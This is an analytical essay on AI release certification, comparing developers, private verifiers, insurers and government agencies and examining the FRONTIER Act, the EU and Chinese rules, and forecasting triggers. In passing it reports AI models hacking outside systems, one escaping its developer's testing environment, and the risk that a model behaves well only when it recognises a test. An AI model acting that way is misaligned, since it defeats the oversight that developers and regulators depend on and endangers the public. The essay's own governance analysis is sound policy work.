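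In these fields, the main reforms came after people had died or lost their savings. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit noted that scandals had helped drive reform in sustainability certification, and urged those who govern AI to act before one happens in their field. Aviation can also learn from near misses, which American pilots have been able to report to NASA in confidence since 1976. Reporting an unintentional mistake usually protects a pilot from a penalty, and because NASA can't fine anyone or take away a licence, pilots are more willing to tell it what went wrong.

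## Who should hold the authority to certify

The FAA can ground pilots, but in the United States and Britain, nobody outside the developer has comparable power over a new AI model. That power could go to the developer itself, a licensed private verifier, an insurer or a government agency. There is also a serious argument for having no certifier.

A good certifier would understand the evidence, gain nothing from either answer, answer to the people who bear the risk, decide quickly, and be able to stop a release. No candidate manages all five:

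| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability to people at risk | Speed | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best of all | Poor | Poor | Days | Complete, until it publishes the weights |
| Licensed verifier | Good, if it gets access | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Indirect, through its licence | Weeks to months | Only if the law requires its certificate |
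| Insurer | Little data on catastrophes | Good, up to the policy limit | Poor | Weeks | Only if the law requires cover |
| Government agency | Patchy | No stake in sales, but open to political pressure | Best of all | Slow, unless it has a deadline | Strong, if a statute grants it |

### The developer

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and they can act faster than any regulator could. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

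OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. It can recommend deployment, more testing or better protection, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a safety committee of the board oversees their decisions. The committee can halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally requested a delay, in testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring.

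OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and uses tests, expert opinion and a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a new tier. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the conditions under which they might no longer hold. The framework doesn't state a probability of disaster above which OpenAI would refuse to release a model, so the evaluator's 2 per cent wouldn't settle whether to release it, just as it didn't for the two officials.

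OpenAI has since added safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and before public release. Reviewing a model before staff use is an improvement, because a model that can hack may do damage from inside the company. But OpenAI still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

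Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards and sought comments from inside and outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision on whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the directors, but the policy didn't require either body's consent.

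Developers do sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI also decided which safeguards were strong enough.

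The obvious objection to letting developers certify their own models is that a developer bears only part of the losses from a disaster, which in the earlier example raised its threshold for release from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. A developer also doesn't have to keep to its own standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August OpenAI said its framework, largely written in 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI may well have been right, but a certifier that rewrites the standard while its own model awaits approval will struggle to show that its interest in releasing the model didn't influence the changes.

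Defenders of self-certification reply that companies will be careful because they want to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Some evidence suggests otherwise. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Concern for reputation also works best at preventing harms that customers notice and that the company survives. The developer's knowledge is a strong reason to require it to hand over its evidence, but a weak reason to let it decide how much risk other people should bear.

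### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies promised:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
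- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies set dates on 3 December. Each is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

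The auditors can inspect the controls, criticise them and report to the board, but the published commitments don't give them the power to refuse or delay a release, or to set the level of acceptable risk. The deadline for hiring auditors also comes a month before the deadline for having any minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A developer could therefore meet every commitment on time and still release a new model before its auditor had finished.

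Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Amodei's description is more accurate. An auditor who reports to independent directors is harder to ignore than one who reports to the head of product, and a certifier, if one existed, could use the auditor's findings. But the accord leaves the developer in charge of releases.

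### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets" to provide outside control without relying on a slow and under-informed agency. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, and a firm that did its job badly could lose its licence. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, prefers "private governance", a voluntary scheme that would protect participating developers from lawsuits. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the reasoning behind both proposals. Legislators understand AI systems less well than the laboratories do, and rules fixed in advance can't keep up. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods.

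Hadfield's version divides the work sensibly, because an accountable government chooses the acceptable risk and specialists work out how to measure it. The government still has to know whether a verifier is keeping risk to that level. It could count cases of common harms, such as fraud against a chatbot's users, but a catastrophe may never happen. For catastrophes, it would have to judge verifiers by their methods, and so would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

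California's experience shows how much a proposal of this kind can shrink on its way into law. An early version of Senate Bill 813, which the non-profit Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved private body. The version that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes, from January 2026, would have created a state commission on AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September with neither the shield nor the commission. (AI Frontiers wrote that the bill had failed, which is true only of the liability shield.)

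The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire an IVO to build or deploy a model, and the state does not endorse the models that IVOs assess. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An IVO's report is therefore evidence, like a forecast, and hardly counts as a certificate.

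A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and that a software trade association opposed them, fearing a patchwork of state rules. The laws put little burden on OpenAI, since they don't require it to hire anyone, though it also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

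Connecticut comes closer to real certification. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them will help a company in court but won't protect it completely. It meets the definition of a certificate because it changes the company's legal position, but it affects who pays after an accident and doesn't control whether the model may go on sale.

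Illinois requires audits but not certificates. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that frontier developers there must undergo an independent audit every year. An annual audit suits a company's general procedures better than individual releases, because a developer may launch several models between audits. In Congress, a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs).

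AI Frontiers' main objection to these schemes is that the developer typically chooses and pays the verifier. The credit rating agencies had the same arrangement, and it did the most damage once a few large banks controlled most of the business. AI verifiers would depend on a few large customers from the start. If the six signatories of the White House accord were a verifier's only customers and each bought about the same amount of work, refusing one a certificate could cost the verifier a sixth of its income.

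Letting developers choose their verifier raises the risk of mistaken certificates even if every verifier is honest and none lowers its standards. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each of Connecticut's five verifiers independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger. A developer assigned one verifier at random has a 20 per cent chance of getting a mistaken certificate, but if it can keep asking until one says yes, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

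Under California's law, an IVO may accept market rates from the company it assesses, but payment can't depend on the result, and the IVO can't rely on the company for its operations or management. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still take next year's contract to another verifier. A state could go further by assigning verifiers by lot, paying them from a levy on developers, and publishing every refusal to certify. The verifier could then be a good source of evidence. It still wouldn't be accountable to the people at risk, so somebody accountable to them would have to set the threshold it applies.

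### Insurers

AI Frontiers would instead make liability insurance compulsory. An insurer that wrongly judges a model safe has to pay the claims from its own capital, unlike a verifier, which has already collected its fee.

With a 2 per cent annual risk of a $200 billion loss, the fair premium for full cover is $4 billion a year. An insurer that believed the risk was 1 per cent might charge $2 billion and would lose $2 billion a year on average, so it has a strong reason to get the forecast right. A developer facing the $4 billion premium won't release a model that brings only $2 billion a year in benefits.

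The arrangement fails when the loss is larger than anyone can insure. In American nuclear power, each reactor carries $500 million of private cover, and a pool funded by the whole industry brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Federal law caps the companies' liability at that total. Suppose an AI policy had a limit of $20 billion. At a 2 per cent risk the fair premium would fall to $400 million, and a developer expecting to gain $2 billion would pay it. With fair premiums, the developer would go ahead at any risk below 2/22, or about 9 per cent, which is the same poor threshold that an uninsured developer with $20 billion to lose would use.

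Insurers also have little data for pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe. They can price car insurance well because they see thousands of accidents, but no AI catastrophe has produced a claim. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies.

Compulsory insurance would still be worth having for smaller harms, and a certifier could use insurers' prices as forecasts backed by money. The certifier would have to interpret those prices carefully, because a premium of 3 per cent of the sum insured might reflect a 3 per cent risk, or a 2 per cent risk plus a generous allowance for profit and uncertainty. Somebody would also have to decide how much cover the law required, which would largely determine how much risk the developer imposes on everyone else.

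### A government agency

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued for public authority in a letter to Senate leaders that 20 organisations signed. The organisations asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory standards, arguing that companies had broken the public's trust and that voluntary transparency lets them decide how much to disclose. They also wanted compulsory independent audits. They didn't specify who should approve each release, and a government could set the standards while leaving inspections to others.

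The strongest reason to give an agency the final decision is that acceptable risk is a political question. If officials set the threshold at 1 per cent, voters who think that is reckless can replace the politicians who appointed those officials. An agency can also act against companies that don't cooperate, if the law gives it more power than Britain's AI Security Institute has.

In "An FDA for AI?" (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product partly or wholly on the basis of required experiments. They doubt that it would suit frontier AI if governments applied it simplistically. The product is hard to define when a developer keeps updating it, and nobody can attach reliable probabilities to some of the harms. The risks may also spread from one place to another,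 and many companies and people are involved in building and using each system. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could ease these problems.

Defining the product seems the most manageable difficulty. A certificate, like an audit finding, can cover one version of a model and lapse when the developer changes it. Uncertainty about the harms is more serious, but it affects every candidate certifier equally, including developers, who don't know the probability that their own models will cause a catastrophe.

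Speed is a harder problem. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on government review of advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order provides for about a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that even this is optional. If delay costs $500 million for every six weeks, as in the earlier example, a month costs about $360 million and 90 days about $1.07 billion, more than half the value of a model with $2 billion of benefits.

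*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger draft bill from a group of senators. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

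When an agency is short of staff, it matters whether it must approve every release or can only block releases. Suppose developers finish ten models in a year and the agency can properly review four. The other six wait if every release needs a certificate, but go on sale unreviewed if the agency has only a veto. The FDA uses a compromise for the first human trials of a new drug, which a company may start 30 days after filing its plans unless the agency orders it to hold off. A similar rule would give AI developers a predictable date, but it would work only if the agency could extend the period when a model looked dangerous or the developer had left out evidence.

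None of this is law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election. On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate AI safety bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) explains that a single objection defeats such a request, so the episode shows little about how many senators supported the bill.

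The most troubling objection to a government certifier is the risk of political misuse. A president could block a model because its developer had criticised the administration, or approve a friend's model without proper scrutiny. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this plausible. Basu describes Amodei, the company's chief executive, as a bogeyman to Trump's movement. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measure in March as probable retaliation, although an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand while the case continued. A power to certify models would give officials a much more direct way to punish a developer.

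Published standards, written reasons and the right to go to court would all help, but mostly against wrongful refusals. The Senate draft included the right to go to court. A developer whose model the agency blocks can easily show a court that it was injured. Members of the public who face a slightly higher chance of catastrophe because the agency approved a model may lack standing, as the plaintiffs in the Texas election case did. A statute should therefore also let somebody, such as an inspector general or a state attorney general, challenge an approval. A fixed term for the agency's head would make favours harder to arrange.

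An agency may also know too little to judge the evidence it is given, as the FAA did with MCAS. But a certifier can question the evidence about a model without being able to build one. A government can recruit people who find things developers missed, as the AI Security Institute shows. An agency can also hire outside evaluators, and the law can require developers to open their records.

A public agency has the best claim to the final decision, provided that a statute limits what it may consider. Its limited knowledge and slowness are serious weaknesses, but funding and a deadline would do much to fix them. No amount of funding would give a developer, a verifier or an insurer the right to decide how much risk the public should accept. The agency's claim is much weaker where the government punishes its critics and the courts can't stop it. In that case, it would probably be safer to have independent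 verifiers apply a published standard.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires something close to certification, usually provided by the supplier itself. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment. For most of these systems, the supplier checks its own work against the law's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, which it legally needs to sell the system, and attaches the CE mark. An outside laboratory, which the law calls a notified body, is involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products such as medical devices that already needed one. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

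The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents, but they don't need a certificate before release. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains the decision in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI says it considers every six months whether to update these reports for its most capable models, or sooner if something has seriously undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

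So a company that sells a recruitment tool will have to sign a declaration of conformity, while the developer of the far more powerful model inside it won't. This is partly reasonable, because an assessor can check a recruitment tool against a defined use. But the catastrophe in the evaluator's forecast would come from the general-purpose model, where the EU relies on its power to intervene afterwards, and intervening can achieve very little once the weights are public.

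Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the government's internet regulator before they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

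The accompanying technical standard is unusually specific. It lists 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and breach of privacy. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones, so a developer cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

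A clear numerical rule like this makes the decision fast and predictable, but these numbers have almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. The test suits the regulator's main aim of controlling what ordinary users read. It is also the clearest example of the political misuse that critics of a government certifier fear, because the certifier first checks for loyalty to the state.

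### Doing without a certificate

Some people would rather have no certifier. They argue that tests can't rule out very rare failures, new kinds of attack or a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test, and that the developer will keep changing the model anyway. A certifier who declared a model safe would therefore be claiming something nobody knows, and people would rely on that claim as investors relied on AAA ratings. These critics think governments should replace the certificate with continuous assurance, meaning constant monitoring, repeated tests, prompt incident reports and a standing power to intervene.

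The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and notes that there is little agreement on the key risks. The center still thinks that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise.

The argument is a good one against certifying that a model is safe, but it is much weaker against a narrower certificate. A certifier could declare that the developer had completed the required tests, that the best available estimate of the risk was below the public threshold, and that permission would last for six months or until the model changed. Each of those statements could be true after a finite number of tests. Some readers would still take the certificate as a promise of safety, just as voters may take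 an election certificate as a guarantee of every voting machine, so it would need careful wording.

Under continuous assurance, someone must still decide whether to release a model before there is anything to monitor, and the developer makes that decision alone unless someone else has to agree. Later, when monitoring reveals something worrying, somebody must judge whether it is bad enough to switch the model off. That person needs nearly everything a certifier needs, including a threshold, legal authority and protection from political pressure. The main difference is that the model stays in use while they decide.

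How much that matters depends on whether anyone can still stop the model after release. Suppose the evaluator's 2 per cent forecast assumes no monitoring, and that monitoring would catch three in five developing catastrophes in time. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the risk falls to 0.8 per cent, below the 1 per cent threshold from the earlier example. If the developer publishes the weights, monitors can't shut down the copies other people run, and the risk stays at 2 per cent. A certifier could reasonably allow the hosted release on a short, renewable permit and refuse to allow publication of the weights.

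## How far an evaluator's finding should bind the certifier

Suppose a public agency decides which models may go on sale, and its threshold is a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe. The evaluator reports 2 per cent. The agency's own staff have read the same evidence and believe the risk is 0.5 per cent. The law could give the agency any of five instructions, and they also matter when the evaluator is the more optimistic side:

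| What the law tells the agency | Evaluator reports 2%, agency believes 0.5% | Evaluator reports 0.5%, agency believes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| It may read the finding | Can approve without comment | Can refuse without comment |
| It must answer the finding | Can approve, with published reasons | Can refuse, with published reasons |
| It must follow the finding unless it can rebut it | Must refuse, unless its evidence would satisfy a court | Must approve, unless its evidence would satisfy a court |
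| It can't approve against the finding | Must refuse | Can refuse |
| It must act on the finding automatically | Must refuse | Must approve |

The FDA works under the weakest rule, which is why it could approve aducanumab against its advisers' votes.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 proposal for a federal law, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI's job would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

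Khan (2026), in a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that a mandatory evaluation of this kind is close to advisory. It would also bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, because a missed deadline would lead to automatic permission. Khan suggests a short extension instead, which would fix the worst of the problem. Publishing reasons puts some pressure on a developer, because customers and courts can read them. But a developer that accepts a 2 per cent risk still exposes everyone to it, however well it explains its decision.

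In American wildlife law, a finding can strongly influence a decision without formally binding anyone. A federal agency that wants to build a dam must ask the Fish and Wildlife Service whether the project would jeopardise an endangered species. The agency may go ahead against the Service's opinion, but it has to justify doing so on a subject it knows less about, and its staff risk penalties if protected animals die. The Service's biologists therefore have most of the real authority over the dam, and the Supreme Court observed in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that these opinions have a "virtually determinative effect".

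A rule against approving a model over the evaluator's objection suits a dangerous product better. If the agency gives the two estimates equal weight, their average is 1.25 per cent, whichever estimate is higher. That is above the threshold, so the agency should refuse in both columns of the table. Only this rule requires it to refuse in the first column and leaves it free to refuse in the second. The rule will sometimes be too strict. If the evaluator's estimate is 1.2 per cent and the agency's is 0.5, the average is 0.85, which is below the threshold, but the agency still can't approve the model.

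Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's proposal, suggested something close to the reverse. Under one set of options, an agency could fine a developer, stop its further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. But it couldn't act on its own estimate of the risk. It would need to show that reports were missing, that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or that the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". An agency that believed the risk was 2 per cent could not act if a qualified evaluator had properly examined the model and reported 0.5 per cent.

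That limit would protect developers from officials with a grudge, and Anthropic has good reason to want it. It would also expose the public to the evaluator's mistakes. If the agency's staff noticed a danger that the evaluator had missed, they could only argue that the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access. Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significant", so the evaluator would decide how much risk was too much.

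### When evaluators disagree

Suppose the agency has hired three evaluators, who report risks of 0.4, 0.8 and 2 per cent. The median is below the 1 per cent threshold, but the mean is 1.07 per cent. If the law requires the agency to follow the evaluators without specifying how to combine their forecasts, the agency can decide whether the combined risk exceeds the threshold by choosing between the median and the mean.

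The law could instead count verdicts. Suppose each evaluator misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly condemns 10 per cent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Who can block a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 48.8% | 0.1% |

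If 100 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, letting any one of three evaluators block a release stops about ten more dangerous models than majority voting does, but it also blocks about 219 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is probably true when a model could cause a catastrophe, but a majority vote would be enough for a chatbot that might give poor tax advice. In practice the evaluators' errors will overlap, so the panel will catch fewer dangerous models than the table shows.

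Before counting votes, the agency should find out what the evaluators disagree about. If one evaluator forecasts 2 per cent because the model might help a novice grow a virus, and the others doubt that it could, a human uplift study could resolve more of the disagreement than another round of forecasts. The agency should not rely on discussion alone, since months of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament hardly changed anyone's mind.

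Developers and evaluators will disagree too. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and state whether it disagreed with the developer about the overall level of risk. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

### The FRONTIER Act

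The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, sets out in detail how an evaluator's finding could lead to a government order. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

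The bill isn't law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows that it went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. In September Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, was still urging the House to take it up. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

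The process would work like this:

1. **Hiring a verifier.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses the IVOs. A developer must hire one if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It chooses which one, and must give it unredacted records.
2. **Regular reports.** At least every six months, the IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say what it will correct, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.
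3. **Referral.** If the IVO decides that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
4. **Provisional order.** The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
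5. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
6. **Final order.** If the Secretary makes a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, a final order can follow for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
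7. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who breaks one wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

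None of this has to happen before a release. The developer must register with the government and publish a report on a new model by the day it goes on sale, but it may deploy the model without approval from the IVO or the Secretary. A model released the day after a six-monthly report could be in use for almost six months before the next one. At a 2 per cent yearly risk, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 1 per cent. The IVO can refer a dangerous model sooner, even during development, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the IVO to finish examining the model.

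A referral doesn't guarantee an order either. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, notes that nothing obliges the Secretary to act on the information. The duty to refer also covers the IVOs of only about five companies, although the Secretary could issue an order against any frontier developer. The post adds that the bill gives the new office no money and no power to demand documents. The bill requires written reasons for an order, but the Secretary could ignore a referral without giving any. On the most important question, the Secretary would therefore be under the weakest rule in the table. A small amendment requiring a published answer to each referral within, say, a week would greatly improve the bill.

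A rival Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the largest models to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before putting those models on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines these levels as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is essentially the formula *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*), and the verifier supplies all three numbers.

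An IVO can use its expertise to estimate the probability of a loss, but it has no special standing to put a value on that loss. Two IVOs that both forecast 0.7 per cent could still disagree, as the two certifiers did, over whether the loss would be $200 billion or $400 billion. Since the developer picks the IVO, it can look for one that uses the lower figure.

Congress could say how much risk is too much and still leave the testing methods open. Supporters of the bill's open standard are right about the methods. Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard without writing a single testing method into law, and King argues that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. The bill already directs the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for assessments. These could include a maximum risk or a set of values for IVOs to use, but the bill does not require either.

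The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. They can lose their licence if a model they verified falls short, but not if they reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. A cautious IVO might therefore list every weakness it can think of, and the Under Secretary would have to guess which ones mattered.

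### Is 2 per cent a year "imminent"?

The catastrophe in the evaluator's forecast would kill more than a thousand people, far above the bill's minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Suppose it would happen in a way the bill covers, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. The model then fails the test of acceptable mitigation, given the $2 billion benefit and $200 billion loss used earlier. The IVO should say so in its next report and recommend corrections.

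Whether it must also alert the Secretary within 72 hours depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This could mean that the *risk* must be present, in which case a yearly risk of 2 per cent qualifies as soon as anyone can use the model, or that the *catastrophe* must be close. Few people would call a catastrophe impending at a yearly risk of 2 per cent, which amounts to about 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400, over the 45 days of a provisional order and 0.5 per cent over the 90 days of a final one.

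A court would probably prefer the narrower reading. If every material risk from a model in use counted as imminent, the word "imminent" would exclude almost nothing, and the bill's slower procedure for ordinary shortcomings would have little purpose.

On that reading, the model fails the bill's test, but its short-term risk is too low to justify an order. The developer could reply to each of the IVO's reports without correcting the model and keep selling it, unless the Under Secretary's regulations made the corrections compulsory. The chance of a catastrophe over ten years would be about 18 per cent, yet a catastrophe would not look imminent in any 90-day period. Congress could close this gap by giving the Secretary a numerical threshold for issuing an order, such as a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe within the next year.

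### Forecasts that trigger a pause

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposed that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting systems inside every leading laboratory. The systems would have read-only access to code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the laboratory carried on as planned. A high enough forecast would trigger a pause in frontier development.

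Abaluck argues for putting forecasters inside the laboratories because most existing safety policies respond to abilities that a model has already shown, and by then a dangerous change may have happened. Systems that can read the research as it happens might predict such a change.

The forecasting systems would run in sealed environments without outside network access, so that a system built on Anthropic's Claude, for example, couldn't pass OpenAI's code to Anthropic. They would send out only probabilities, along with sealed explanations for the regulator.

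Each forecast would be as precise as a contract on a betting market. Abaluck gives an example with five parts:

| What the forecast must fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI gives outsiders general access to a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| The outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| The deadline | 1 June 2029 |
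| The place | Anywhere in the world |
| The model's role | The incident wouldn't have happened without GPT-7, or the model contributed substantially |

The last part would be hard to judge even after a disaster, because investigators would have to work out what the attackers could have done without the model. The other parts are clear, and much better than "imminent".

Before anyone relied on the systems, they would have to show skill at forecasting events more common than catastrophes. Abaluck wants them to beat public forecasts of, for example, release dates and the test scores of unreleased models. They would also have to forecast warning signs, including biosecurity failures that stop short of disaster and how much one model can speed up the training of another. Both tests would compare the systems with superforecasters and prediction markets. People would supplement the systems until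 they matched the best human forecasters. Passing these tests would still leave the usual doubt about whether the skill carries over to catastrophes.

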